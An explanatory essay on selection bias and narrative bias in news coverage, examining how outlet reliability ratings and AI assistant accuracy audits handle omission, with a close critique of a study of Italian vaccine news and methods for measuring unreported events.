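# Selection bias in news sources and AI assistants: what accuracy audits miss

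## What are narrative bias and selection bias, and what do reliability ratings measure?

In media studies, selection bias is a systematic tilt in a source's choice of which events or facts to cover. Narrative bias is a systematic tilt in how a source presents the events it covers. (Statisticians also use "selection bias" for a distorted sample, a related but different idea.) A source can have either bias without the other, and it can have selection bias without making any false statements.

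Suppose a new vaccine has six newsworthy setbacks in a year, including a recalled batch and a rare side effect, and six newsworthy successes, including a good trial result and a fall in hospital admissions. One outlet soberly and accurately reports only the setbacks, and another reports only the successes just as accurately. A fact-checker could check every sentence in both and find nothing to correct. Readers of the first outlet would have good reason to think the vaccine was failing, while readers of the second would not have heard about the side effect.

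Several organisations rate news outlets for reliability, and researchers and technology companies use those ratings to estimate how much misinformation people see. Journalists and researchers have recently begun to test AI assistants such as ChatGPT too, often by checking whether their answers are true. What these ratings and tests score determines whether they would detect the slant of either vaccine outlet, or the same slant in an assistant's answers.

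### Older names for the two biases

The distinction is older than these terms. D'Alessio and Allen (2000) pooled 59 quantitative studies of partisan bias in coverage of US presidential campaigns since 1948 and sorted the bias into three types. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for one party's stories over the other's. Coverage bias is an imbalance in the space or airtime each party receives. Statement bias concerns how favourable the coverage is. They found no significant bias in newspapers, virtually none in newsmagazines, and small, probably insubstantial coverage and statement biases in network television news. So a researcher can use these categories without assuming that the press is biased.

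Groeling (2013) reduced the scheme to two categories, selection bias (what to cover) and presentation bias (how to cover it). *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) describes both his scheme and the earlier one. *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues, 2024), a study of Italian vaccine news, uses nearly the same pair as Groeling. It lists gatekeeping, filtering and agenda bias as other names for selection bias, and presentation and statement bias as other names for narrative bias. Coverage bias has no separate category in a two-way scheme. It probably belongs with selection, because a broadcaster that gives one party ten minutes and the other thirty seconds has chosen what to include, whatever its tone.

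Groeling's definition also requires the distortion to be systematic, not random. No newspaper has the resources to report everything, as *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) points out, so one missed story proves very little. The selection has to lean repeatedly in one direction to count as bias. The lean need not be deliberate, and *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) treats the forms of bias as the same whatever the motive, even if there is none.

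### Leaving out an event and leaving out a fact

An outlet can ignore an event, or it can cover the event and leave out a fact that would change the reader's view of it. These two kinds of omission differ in how easy they are to find.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example of a missing fact from a conservative German newspaper. The newspaper reported that only half of the respondents to a poll considered the public broadcaster ARD's programmes politically balanced, while 22 percent thought they leaned left. The article never mentioned the remaining respondents, who made up more than a quarter of the total. A reader can notice this omission by adding up the figures. Usually the text contains no such clue, and the reader needs to know about the event from another source.

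An event that an outlet leaves out is even harder to notice, because there is no article to check. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Galeazzi and colleagues observed that a small sample of articles can reveal narrative bias, whereas detecting selection bias requires a large corpus gathered over a long period. Even with such a corpus, nobody has a record of all the events the outlet could have covered.

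Researchers disagree about how to classify the omission of a fact. Galeazzi and colleagues treat it as part of an article's narrative and limit selection bias to the choice of events. Under their scheme, an article that reports an adverse event but neglects the vaccine's effectiveness has an anti-vaccine narrative. Media Bias Detector's *Methodology*, from a University of Pennsylvania project, puts the preferential choice of stories, facts, people, events and viewpoints under one definition of bias. The difference matters when comparing news outlets with AI assistants, because an assistant answering a single question mostly chooses among facts and viewpoints, and much less often among events. A result about outlets' choice of events therefore does not necessarily apply to assistants.

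### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

A reliability rating is a third party's judgement of how trustworthy a news outlet is. One of the best-known raters is NewsGuard, a New York company that launched in 2018. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, a trained journalist assesses the site against nine criteria, drafts a written explanation, and contacts the publisher about any criterion the site is likely to fail. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the result. Each criterion is pass-fail and worth a fixed number of points, for a total of 100.

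| Criterion | Points | Could selective coverage cost a site these points? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 | In extreme cases, if the site makes a claim and leaves out all of the overwhelming evidence against it |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Yes, if coverage is one-sided and the site hides an owner or funder who shares its views |
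| Corrects errors | 12.5 | No |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Yes, if story selection is clearly one-sided and the site does not disclose its perspective |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | No |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | No |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | No |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | No |
| Names content creators | 5 | No |

Only the criterion on news and opinion explicitly mentions the choice of stories. According to its summary, outlets should not "egregiously cherry pick facts or stories to advance opinions". But a site that uses its choice of stories to advance an agenda may still pass if it describes that perspective somewhere prominent, such as an about page.

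If the setbacks-only outlet is accurate and well run in every other respect but doesn't disclose its perspective, it loses 12.5 points and scores 87.5, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". If it states clearly that it exists to report the risks of vaccines, it can score 100. It would have to do something else wrong to score much below 87.5. For example, it could lose another 18 points for responsible reporting and 7.5 for disclosure if it hid a sympathetic funder, which would leave it at 62.

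These sums assume that analysts apply the criteria as written. A strict analyst might decide that a site that never mentions a success is egregiously misleading and deduct the 22 points too, but the wording does not fit that case very well. It covers omissions inside a story, where the site makes a claim and leaves out contrary evidence.

There is a reasonable case for NewsGuard's approach. Disclosure lets readers discount what they read. And a rater who marked outlets down for their mix of stories would have to say what the right mix was, and could then be accused of political bias. NewsGuard stresses that its criteria are apolitical, saying, for example, that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a corrections process. The drawback is that an analyst has little basis for judging whether story selection is "clearly one-sided". The scoring process includes no step for comparing a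 site's coverage with a list of the events it could have covered.

### How other raters treat omission

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, gives omission an explicit weight. The site, which mainly uses the US political spectrum, publishes a factual score and a separate bias score. The factual score runs from 0 (best) to 10. Failed fact checks make up 40 percent of it, sourcing 25 percent, transparency 25 percent, and a category for one-sidedness, omission and propaganda 10 percent. The bias score runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and 15 percent of it reflects the balance of straight news reporting, in story selection or article content.

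These weights are small enough that the worst possible mark changes little by itself. An outlet with a 10 for one-sidedness and perfect marks on everything else would have a factual score of 1.0, which still earns the label "High". An outlet with −10 for news balance and zero on the other components of the bias score would score −1.5, which is within the range for "Least Biased". These examples show how much each component weighs, but they are poor predictions of actual ratings, because a real outlet that lopsided would probably receive points on the economic and social scales as well, and Media Bias/Fact Check has a separate pseudoscience category for sites that mainly promote anti-vaccination views.

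The small sample is arguably a bigger obstacle than the weights. Media Bias/Fact Check tells its reviewers to look for bias by omission, but requires them to read only ten headlines and five full stories. Five stories are enough to judge an outlet's tone, but not its selection of stories. If all five are about vaccine setbacks, the outlet may be favoring such stories, or there may have been an unusual number of setbacks that week.

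Of the three raters, Ad Fontes Media, which plots outlets on a chart of reliability against political bias, comes closest to comparing outlets' choice of events. Its analysts often take articles from different sites on the same day to judge omission and topic selection within one news cycle. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that both then feed into the bias score through a component called "Comparison". A story that leaves out something important can also lose points for reliability. But an outlet can get a full rating on 15 articles, which the staff pick for their prominence, and it isn't obvious where a preference for vaccine setbacks would sit on a left–right axis.

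### What agreement between raters shows

Raters tend to rank outlets in a similar order despite using different methods. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. Together the sets covered 11,520 web domains, though many domains were missing from some sets. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After estimating the missing ratings, the researchers found that a single underlying component explained 68 percent of the variation in scores.

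Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts agree because they are picking up true differences in journalistic standards, and six groups are unlikely to have arrived at much the same ranking by accident. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings measure everything that matters, because the raters started from related ideas of quality. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compared two rating organisations and found that their criteria were similar, though not identical, and were rooted in common principles of good journalism. Raters who share a starting point are likely to agree about what those principles cover and to neglect the same things.

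Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging many ratings reduces the effect of one rater's bias but does not remove a bias that all the raters share. The same limit applies to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later dataset of 24,000 domains that merges ratings in much the same way.

Some of the agreement may also come from easy cases. The combined scores run from 0 for Natural News, a site at the bottom of several lists, to 1 for Reuters. Raters can tell those two apart without being able to distinguish between two accurate outlets that choose different stories. Lin and colleagues note that the *New York Times* scores 0.86 even though its content can be factually accurate and still lean left.

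Partisan sites often receive low ratings, but not necessarily because of the stories they choose. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, the researcher Lühring explains that smaller, highly partisan sources tend to lack editorial practices and transparency measures, which are key criteria for NewsGuard. A partisan site that corrected its errors and named its owners would presumably receive a much higher rating.

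Galeazzi and colleagues concluded that, for Italian vaccine news, third-party ratings matched narrative bias well but identified selection bias poorly. A rating could be a useful guide to selection where outlets with good practices also choose events evenly.

### From rating outlets to auditing AI assistants

In an audit of AI assistants, auditors ask one or more assistants a set of questions and score the answers against a standard. An accuracy audit scores only whether the statements in an answer are true, not what the answer leaves out. For NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), analysts tested 11 chatbots in May on 10 provably false claims that were spreading online, and tracked whether each chatbot repeated a claim, debunked it or refused to engage. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the US broadcaster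 and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia and put them to chatbots and search engines.

Other audits apply a broader standard. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union assessed how four AI assistants answered news questions across 18 countries and 14 languages. They found that 45 percent of responses had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

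NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its ratings of outlets can now appear inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, next to each source the assistant cites. Only subscribers to NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, see them. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displays TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The score applies to the source rather than the answer, so an answer could cite only outlets with perfect scores and still leave out information the user needed.

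In June, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted for reliability (NewsGuard, 2026). The ratings determine which reporting the chatbot can use, so any bias in which events publishers cover that the ratings don't measure can carry over into its material. Some of these biases may cancel out across so many publishers, but only if they don't mostly run in the same direction.

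## What did the study of Italian vaccine news show about reliability ratings?

Galeazzi and colleagues measured which kinds of vaccine events nearly every Italian news outlet chose to report and how each outlet told those stories, then compared both with fact-checkers' judgements of the outlets. The judgements probably do match selection bias, the choice of events, less closely than they match the narrative, but the gap is narrower than the abstract suggests. They follow the choice of events to some extent, and the main text gives no figure for how much more closely they follow the narrative.

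### The outlets and their posts

The sample contains 682 outlets: 96 newspapers, 462 online-only outlets, 89 television channels and 35 radio stations. The researchers collected 353,530 posts about vaccines that these outlets published on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. Italians argued about vaccines twice in that period, first over a 2017 law that raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccinations from four to ten, and then over Covid-19.

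Brugnoli, Delmastro and colleagues (2025) used the same data in a companion study, *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines*, which describes the collection in more detail. They searched for general words such as "vaccine" and for brand names. The only troublesome false match was *latte vaccino*, Italian for cow's milk.

The 161 outlets labelled questionable produce mainly unverified or false content, and they posted 44,547 of the items, or 12.6 percent. The other 521 outlets are labelled reliable. The labels come from NewsGuard and Italian fact-checking organisations such as Facta, Pagella Politica and Butac. These raters agreed almost completely on the outlets that more than one of them had listed.

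These labels are cruder than the ratings they come from. If NewsGuard takes points off a site only for one-sided story selection, the study presumably still counts the site as reliable, and the label doesn't show the deduction.

Some outlets labelled reliable may never have been rated. In their 2023 preprint, Galeazzi and colleagues merged several lists of questionable sources and labelled every remaining outlet reliable. In *Dynamics of (mis)information flow and engaging power of narratives* (2022), an early version of the companion study, Brugnoli and Delmastro used audience figures to add mainstream media to the outlets that fact-checkers had classified. So the comparison is mostly between outlets on a list of questionable sources and all other outlets. A finer reliability score might have tracked selection bias more closely.

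### Two labels for every item

The researchers also sorted the items by event and by narrative. An event is adverse if it harmed vaccination efforts (a newly discovered side effect), positive if it helped them (a highly effective new vaccine), and neutral if it did neither (the regular figures on a vaccination campaign). A narrative is anti-vax if it stresses only the negative elements of the story, pro-vax if it stresses only the positive ones, and neutral if it is balanced. A sober report on a side effect is therefore a neutral account of an adverse event, and an article that belittles a successful trial is an anti-vax account of a positive event.

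Brugnoli and colleagues labelled 34,303 items by hand, about a tenth of the total. They drew heavily on outlets that specialise in medicine, science and technology so that the set would include enough strong opinions on both sides. They then used it to train two classifiers built on Google's language model BERT, one for events and one for narratives, which labelled the remaining items. The narrative classifier agreed with the human label on 88 percent of test items, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (89 percent).

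Errors in the event labels would distort a measure of selection the most. The same people labeled both the event and the narrative in each item, so an article's angry tone may have led them to label an ambiguous event as adverse. If that happened often, the two biases would appear more closely related than they are.

### How the model separates the two biases

With three event types and three narratives, each outlet's items fall into nine groups. The model treats the number of items in each group as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. The expected number depends on two properties of the outlet:

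log λᵢⱼₖ = αᵢₖ − |xᵢₖ − zⱼₖ|

- λᵢⱼₖ is the expected number of items from outlet *i* with narrative *j* about events of type *k*.
- αᵢₖ is the outlet's propensity to report events of type *k*. A higher value raises the expected number for all three narratives.
- xᵢₖ is the outlet's stance when it covers events of type *k*, as a position on a line from anti-vax to pro-vax.
- zⱼₖ is the "ideal stance" of narrative *j*, meaning its position on the same line. The expected positions are −1 for anti-vax, 0 for neutral and 1 for pro-vax. The preprint fixed them at these values, while the published version lets them move a little.

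The vertical bars give the distance between the outlet's stance and the narrative's position. The expected number of items falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of distance, so an outlet publishes most in the narratives closest to its stance.

Galeazzi and colleagues give the example of an outlet with 3 anti-vax, 6 neutral and 9 pro-vax items about positive events. If the ideal stances are exactly −1, 0 and 1 and the priors are ignored, the best fit is a stance of about 0.66 and a propensity of about 2.5. The expected counts are then 2.4, 6.6 and 9.0, close to the actual ones. If the outlet had published twice as many items of each kind, its stance would be the same and its propensity would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. The model therefore separates an outlet's stance when covering positive events from the number of such stories it publishes.

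Selection bias needs one more step, because a high propensity for positive events could just mean that the outlet publishes a lot. The researchers therefore compare the outlet's propensities for adverse and positive events, which they call propensity factors (PF):

Selection Index = |PF(adverse) − PF(positive)| / √2

If each outlet is a point on a chart with one propensity on each axis, this is its distance from the diagonal, where the two are equal. Propensities are logarithms, so the difference between them reflects a ratio. Take an outlet with four positive items for every adverse one, and suppose that the stance terms are the same for both event types. The difference is ln 4, or 1.39, and the index is 1.39/√2, or about 0.98. It makes no difference whether the outlet published 40 and 10 items or 400 and 100. (Unequal stance terms change the result only a little. With the ideal stances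 fixed as above and the outlet's own stances between −1 and 1, they shift the index by at most about 0.14.)

An outlet with four adverse items for every positive one also scores 0.98 on the index, because the formula measures distance regardless of direction. The index also ignores neutral events, so an outlet could post a thousand routine updates on vaccination figures, four positive stories and one adverse story, and still score 0.98.

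Chance also has a large effect on the results for small outlets. An outlet that has no preference and publishes only five items about positive or adverse events has a 37.5 percent chance of splitting them four to one or more unevenly. The researchers estimated the model with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each outlet. They acknowledge that some ranges are quite wide, but report that the difference in narrative between questionable and reliable outlets remains clear, as do the different levels of selection bias.

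### What the researchers found

Questionable outlets tended to be negative about both adverse and positive events, while reliable outlets were milder about adverse events and more favourable about positive ones. Galeazzi and colleagues checked the extremes of their stance estimates by hand and found outlets known for conspiracy theories at one end and outlets known for being strongly pro-science at the other, which suggests that the estimates are sensible.

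Outlets also differed in which events they reported. Questionable outlets tended strongly to report adverse events and only weakly to report positive ones. Most outlets labelled reliable were close to balance, with a slight preference for positive events on average. However, a small number of strongly pro-science outlets, all labelled reliable, reported many positive events and few adverse ones, which makes them the clearest case of what a reliability label can miss.

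The researchers also measured the correlation between propensity and narrative. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that either one perfectly predicts the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Correlation between propensity and narrative | All outlets | Questionable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive events | 0.420 | 0.460 | 0.266 |
| Neutral events | 0.269 | 0.429 | −0.198 |
| Adverse events | −0.470 | −0.514 | −0.274 |

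Outlets that report more positive events tend to describe them in a pro-vax way, and outlets that report more adverse events tend to describe them in an anti-vax way. The link is weaker among reliable outlets, where the correlation is about 0.27, so how outlets describe events accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in which kind they tend to report. Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that, for reliable outlets, more selection bias does not necessarily imply more narrative bias.

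That conclusion needs some caution, because these correlations use each propensity separately, and the researchers stress that assessing selection bias requires looking at both together. A national newspaper that posts all day will have a high propensity for adverse, neutral and positive events, while a small local radio station will have a low propensity for all of them. These differences in size would obscure the relationship between narrative and selection. Correlating narrative with the difference between the two propensities would be more informative.

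The study also found that outlets with an unbalanced choice of events tended to receive more likes, shares and comments, after adjusting for how much they posted and how many followers they had. Questionable outlets do particularly well on this measure, so their success may be due more to other features of their posts than to the events they choose.

### How much selection bias do the labels miss?

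In their 2023 preprint, Galeazzi and colleagues' main claim was that third-party classifications "fail to separate sources based on selection bias". In the published version, they wrote instead that the classifications are less accurate for selection bias than for narrative bias. This weaker claim fits the results better, because the labels do separate outlets by selection to some extent. Most questionable outlets lean towards adverse events, and most reliable outlets lean, usually slightly, towards positive ones.

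The main text uses charts of each group's scores to show how much less accurate the labels are for selection than for narrative. A single number would make the comparison much easier, such as the probability that a randomly chosen questionable outlet has a higher score than a randomly chosen reliable one. A probability of 50 percent would mean that the score can't distinguish the groups, and 100 percent would mean that it separates them completely. To use invented figures, if the probability were 95 percent for narrative and 60 percent for selection, the labels would be close to useless as a guide to selection. If it were 90 percent for selection, the difference would hardly matter. The published charts suggest some overlap on selection, but a reader can't work out the probability from the text.

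The comparison is also uneven because the researchers score narrative by direction, from anti-vax to pro-vax, while the Selection Index measures only distance from balance. The reliability labels match the direction of narrative well. But some reliable outlets have a strongly pro-vax narrative, and the paper's own definition counts an outlet as biased if it sticks closely to any one narrative. If the researchers had scored narrative by its distance from neutral, the labels would have matched it less well because of those outlets. The labels would also have looked better on selection if the researchers had scored it by direction.

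So it may be more accurate to say that the labels flag outlets whose narrative and choice of events tilt against vaccines, but not outlets that tilt in favour of them. Galeazzi and colleagues come close to this when they describe the ratings as skewed towards a pro-vax narrative and a selection of positive events. They raise the possibility that the raters are ideologically biased, but the skew could also arise without any such bias. The questionable label is for outlets that publish mainly unverified or false content, and most false claims about vaccines are probably anti-vaccine, so a rater who cared only about truth would produce much the same skew. The pro-science outlets might have earned their label by being accurate, even if they reported few side effects.

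The strongest evidence that the labels miss selection bias comes from the study's analysis of retweets by 53,074 Twitter users in 2020 and 2021. The researchers grouped outlets that the same people had retweeted. The group with the most unbalanced choice of events was made up largely of conspiracy and anti-science outlets, and fact-checkers had labelled 65 percent of its members questionable. The second most unbalanced group consisted of outlets widely recognised as pro-science, and fact-checkers had rated it the most reliable group of all. The two most unbalanced groups were therefore at opposite ends of the reliability scale.

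The reliable label evidently covers outlets that lean in either direction. In the conspiracy group, 78 percent of outlets leaned towards adverse events but only 65 percent were questionable, so at least 13 percent of the group must have been reliable outlets with an adverse lean. Some of these leans may be very slight, because the 78 percent includes every outlet on the adverse side of the diagonal, even those very close to it.

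### Narrative bias is not the same as inaccuracy

The published study counts a one-sided item as anti-vax or pro-vax "whether true or not", so its narrative measure picks up facts left out within a story as well as false statements. The study therefore doesn't show that raters check only whether statements are true and ignore what outlets leave out. The preprint could be read that way, because its abstract says that assessments often examine only "the validity of the news (narrative bias)".

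The labels might therefore match the narrative because questionable outlets make false claims, because they leave out the reassuring half of each story, or for both reasons. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It provides evidence about which events outlets choose to cover, but not about whether raters notice when an otherwise accurate article leaves out a fact.

The number of anti-vax items from reliable outlets suggests that the anti-vax label often doesn't indicate falsehood. Brugnoli and Delmastro counted 30,622 anti-vax items from reliable outlets, about 10 percent of what those outlets posted, and 18,994 from questionable outlets, or 43 percent of their posts. Some are doubtless classification errors, but others are probably accurate reports that focus on bad news, such as Italy's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 while regulators examined reports of blood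 clots.

### What counts as a balanced choice of events?

The paper defines balance in two ways. In the text, an outlet has selection bias if its emphasis on one type of event "diverges from the overall distribution of newsworthy events". By this standard, a balanced outlet reflects the actual mix of events. On the Selection Index, however, an outlet scores a perfect zero only if it has equal propensities for adverse and positive events. The two definitions agree only if adverse and positive events are equally common.

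If three positive events occurred for every adverse one, an outlet that covered them in that ratio would score ln 3/√2, or 0.78, and appear quite biased. An outlet that gave equal space to both would score zero, even though it tripled the weight of bad news relative to good. Subtracting ln 3 from the difference between the propensities (positive minus adverse) before taking its absolute value would correct this. The table compares the published index with this corrected version, again assuming equal stance terms.

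| Positive : adverse items | Published index | Index corrected for a 3:1 mix of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| 1:1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3:1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 4:1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 9:1 | 1.55 | 0.78 |

The published index gives the 1:4 and 4:1 outlets the same score, although the 4:1 outlet is close to the true mix and the 1:4 outlet is very far from it. Changing the angle in the index's general formula, which the researchers set at 45 degrees, would not fix this. The propensities of a 3:1 outlet differ by ln 3 however much it publishes, so the line of balance would have to move sideways and keep its slope.

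This flaw affects some findings much more than others. Correcting for the true mix of positive and adverse events moves every outlet by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order from most adverse-leaning to most positive-leaning. The finding that questionable outlets lean further towards adverse events than reliable ones therefore still holds. The claims that most reliable outlets are roughly balanced and that the pro-science outlets are strongly unbalanced are less certain, because they depend on what the true mix was. The pro-science outlets may have been closer to it than the newspapers that looked balanced if positive events were much more common in these years, but they were even more selective than the index suggests if adverse events were more common.

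Galeazzi and colleagues have a partial answer. They say their approach is comparative and doesn't try to quantify every vaccine-related event. Their reference list consists of the events that at least one of the 682 outlets reported, and it seems unlikely that so many outlets with opposing views all missed something important. That is a good defence of the comparison between outlets, but it doesn't establish the true mix of events, and the list would still omit any event that every outlet ignored.

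The paper describes linking each outlet to the events it reported, but its model uses the number of items. Ten posts about one suspended batch add as much to an outlet's adverse count as ten posts about ten separate problems. So the measure combines the choice of events with how often an outlet posts about them, which some researchers would call coverage bias. If an outlet covered an event on its website but never posted the story on social media, that coverage would not count.

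Counting all the items would not give a neutral estimate of the true mix either, because the result would depend on which outlets posted most. In Brugnoli and colleagues' data, questionable outlets produced 31.7 percent of the items before the pandemic and 11.2 percent afterwards. That drop would shift the overall mix even if the events had not changed.

### The effect of the pandemic

The study pools six years of posts, but 93.3 percent of them date from after Italy's first confirmed Covid-19 cases on 30 January 2020, so it is in effect mostly a study of Covid-19 vaccine news. Questionable outlets published 17.0 percent of their posts before that date, compared with 5.3 percent for reliable outlets, so the two groups were not always choosing from the same events.

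This difference in timing could create some apparent selection bias, but probably not much. Suppose that positive and adverse events were equally common before the pandemic, and that positive events were three times as common as adverse ones during it. If every outlet covered the two kinds of events in proportion to how often they occurred at the time, the pooled ratio of positive to adverse items would be about 2.4 for questionable outlets and 2.8 for reliable ones. The groups would differ by only about 0.10 on the index. The apparent bias could be larger for individual outlets that posted mostly in 2017.

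Pooling also hides changes over time and differences between topics. Brugnoli and colleagues found that the anti-vax share of questionable outlets' items fell from 65 percent before the pandemic to 40 percent during it, while reliable outlets' mix of narratives barely changed. They also found that reliable outlets published plenty of pro-vax coverage of vaccine effectiveness, and anti-vax posts on that topic attracted relatively little engagement. Reliable outlets published less pro-vax coverage of vaccine safety, and anti-vax posts about safety attracted the most engagement. This is a correlation, and readers may react more strongly to stories about harm. Still, it shows that coverage can look balanced overall but be thin on the topic that worries people most. The Selection Index can't detect this, because it sorts events only by whether they are good or bad news for vaccination.

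### Evidence from other news

Reliability labels may reflect an outlet's choice of events better for vaccines than for most topics, because the outlets that make false claims about vaccines also tend to prefer bad news about them. On a subject where both sides make false claims, or neither does, readers might learn even less from the labels about which events an outlet chooses to cover. Galeazzi and colleagues suggest applying their method to climate change and abortion, where the relationship between reliability and choice of events could be different.

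*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), a later study, points to the same broad pattern for vaccines in English-language news. It compared how often reliable and unreliable websites covered particular stories. For one story, apparently about adverse reactions to Danish batches of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, unreliable sites published 14 articles for every one on reliable sites. This was the largest gap among the anti-vaccine stories, so typical gaps are smaller. The result supports the view that reliability labels carry some information about which events an outlet prefers to cover.

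Selection bias also occurs well beyond questionable outlets. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the amount of news coverage of subjects such as crime and health risks has little relation to their actual rates, and sometimes an inverse one. This can happen even when every story is accurate and neutral in tone. That research took its rates from administrative records, so unlike the Italian study, it had a measure of events that did not depend on what the outlets chose to publish.

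## How do researchers measure what the news left out?

To show that an outlet systematically leaves out one kind of event, a researcher needs to know which events it could have reported. Nobody has a complete record of those events, which researchers call the unobserved population. D'Alessio and Allen (2000) called this population "unknowable and unidentifiable" in *Media bias in presidential elections*. Chen, Bruno and Roth (2023) quote that phrase in *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* to explain why selection bias is so hard to detect from news content alone.

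Researchers can still study what the news left out by choosing a subject on which someone outside the press keeps records and comparing the coverage with those records. Where no such records exist, they can compare outlets with one another, offer journalists a story and see who takes it, or estimate the number of missing events from the overlap between two lists of events.

### Police records of protests

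Many protests need a permit, so the police have a list of them that doesn't depend on the press. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of protest*, compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with reports in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and three national television networks. *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German journal article on protests in the city in the same two years, reports that most demonstrations received no coverage. It counts 1,209 approved protests in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991, more than half of which had fewer than 25 participants.

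The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its subject was already getting a lot of media attention. In 1991, for example, a protest about the Gulf War was more likely to be covered than one about a subject that was not in the news. Few people would call it bias to prefer a large march to a small one, but the preference for current subjects is more troubling because two marches of the same size can get different treatment. It is also harder to measure. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) observe in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* that it can be difficult to tell which subjects have the media's attention without consulting the same newspapers.

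In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, Oliver and Myers (1999) built a broader list of events in Madison, Wisconsin, that included concerts, street parties and charity runs as well as protests. They gathered permits from several agencies and scanned all 130,000 entries in the city police log for 1994. They found 382 events, of which the city's two daily newspapers mentioned 121, or 32 percent. The papers were more likely to mention events that were large, involved conflict, had business sponsors or took place in central locations. They mentioned all five commercial promotions on the list but only one of the five vigils.

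The papers mentioned 44 percent of standard protest events, such as rallies and marches, but just 19 percent of events with no message for the public, such as concerts and parties. If the list had contained only protests, the 44 percent figure might have looked like neglect.

Oliver and Myers warn that the apparent completeness of police records is "illusory". Madison police officers told them that their policy was not to record law-abiding events, even those they had spent a lot of time policing. The events that newspapers reported but police did not record were mostly indoors on private property, or small and peaceful. The coverage rate also depends on what counts as an event. The researchers excluded 127 permits for handing out literature, none of which led to coverage. Including them would lower the rate from 32 to 24 percent.

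Ortiz and colleagues doubt that researchers can use a measurement of selection in one city to correct newspaper records elsewhere, because the biases differ between outlets, places and periods. They were disagreeing with a 2004 review by Earl and colleagues, which concluded that newspaper data were largely sound if researchers used them with caution. Evidence from the Washington protests gives some support to both views. The German article found that the pattern of selection changed little between 1982 and 1991, although the issues that journalists considered newsworthy did change.

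### Approval polls and unemployment figures

Even with a complete list of events, researchers still wouldn't know which ones an outlet should have chosen. *News as selection bias*, a blog post by a researcher who studies how the media cover opinion polls, argues that an unbiased selection would be a random sample of events, which would be data rather than news. To show political bias, researchers therefore need to compare coverage of events that are about equally newsworthy but help different sides.

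Groeling measured omissions by comparing presidential approval polls run by ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News with what their evening news programmes reported from January 1997 to February 2008. Each network ran its own polls, so it almost certainly knew about any result it left out. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* reported the results shortly before the study appeared in 2008. CBS was 35 percent less likely to report a five-point fall in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33 percent more likely to report a five-point fall than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report* showed the opposite pattern in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three models. It was 67 percent less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton, and 36 percent more likely to report a rise than a fall for Bush.

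A general preference for bad news can't explain this, because it would favour falls in approval for both presidents. The circumstances of the two presidencies might explain some of it. Bush's approval declined for years after a peak in late 2001, so CBS may have seen another fall as a continuation of the same story. Such effects are hard to separate from partisanship with only one president from each party. But Fox covered the same two presidents and leaned in the opposite direction, so circumstances probably don't explain everything.

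Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, used economic statistics in a similar way. A monthly unemployment rate is not a list of events, but it does indicate how much bad economic news there was to report. They counted the articles that mentioned unemployment in 101 US newspapers from 1996 to 2005, using keyword searches. (In one check of 229 search results, 203 were relevant.) They then asked whether newspapers that tend to endorse Democrats react differently to high unemployment when the president is a Democrat. Their model, in slightly simplified notation, is:

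nⱼₜ = αⱼ + ζₜ + βⱼUₜ + γⱼDₜ + φ(Uₜ × Dₜ × Eⱼ) + λ ln sⱼₜ + error

- nⱼₜ is the share of newspaper *j*'s articles in month *t* that mention unemployment.
- Uₜ is the unemployment rate.
- Dₜ is 1 if the president is a Democrat and 0 otherwise.
- Eⱼ is the newspaper's tendency to endorse Democrats, with negative values for a tendency to endorse Republicans.
- sⱼₜ is the total number of articles the newspaper published that month.
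- αⱼ, βⱼ and γⱼ allow each newspaper its own usual level of coverage and its own reactions to unemployment and to the president's party.
- ζₜ captures anything that affects all the newspapers in the same month.

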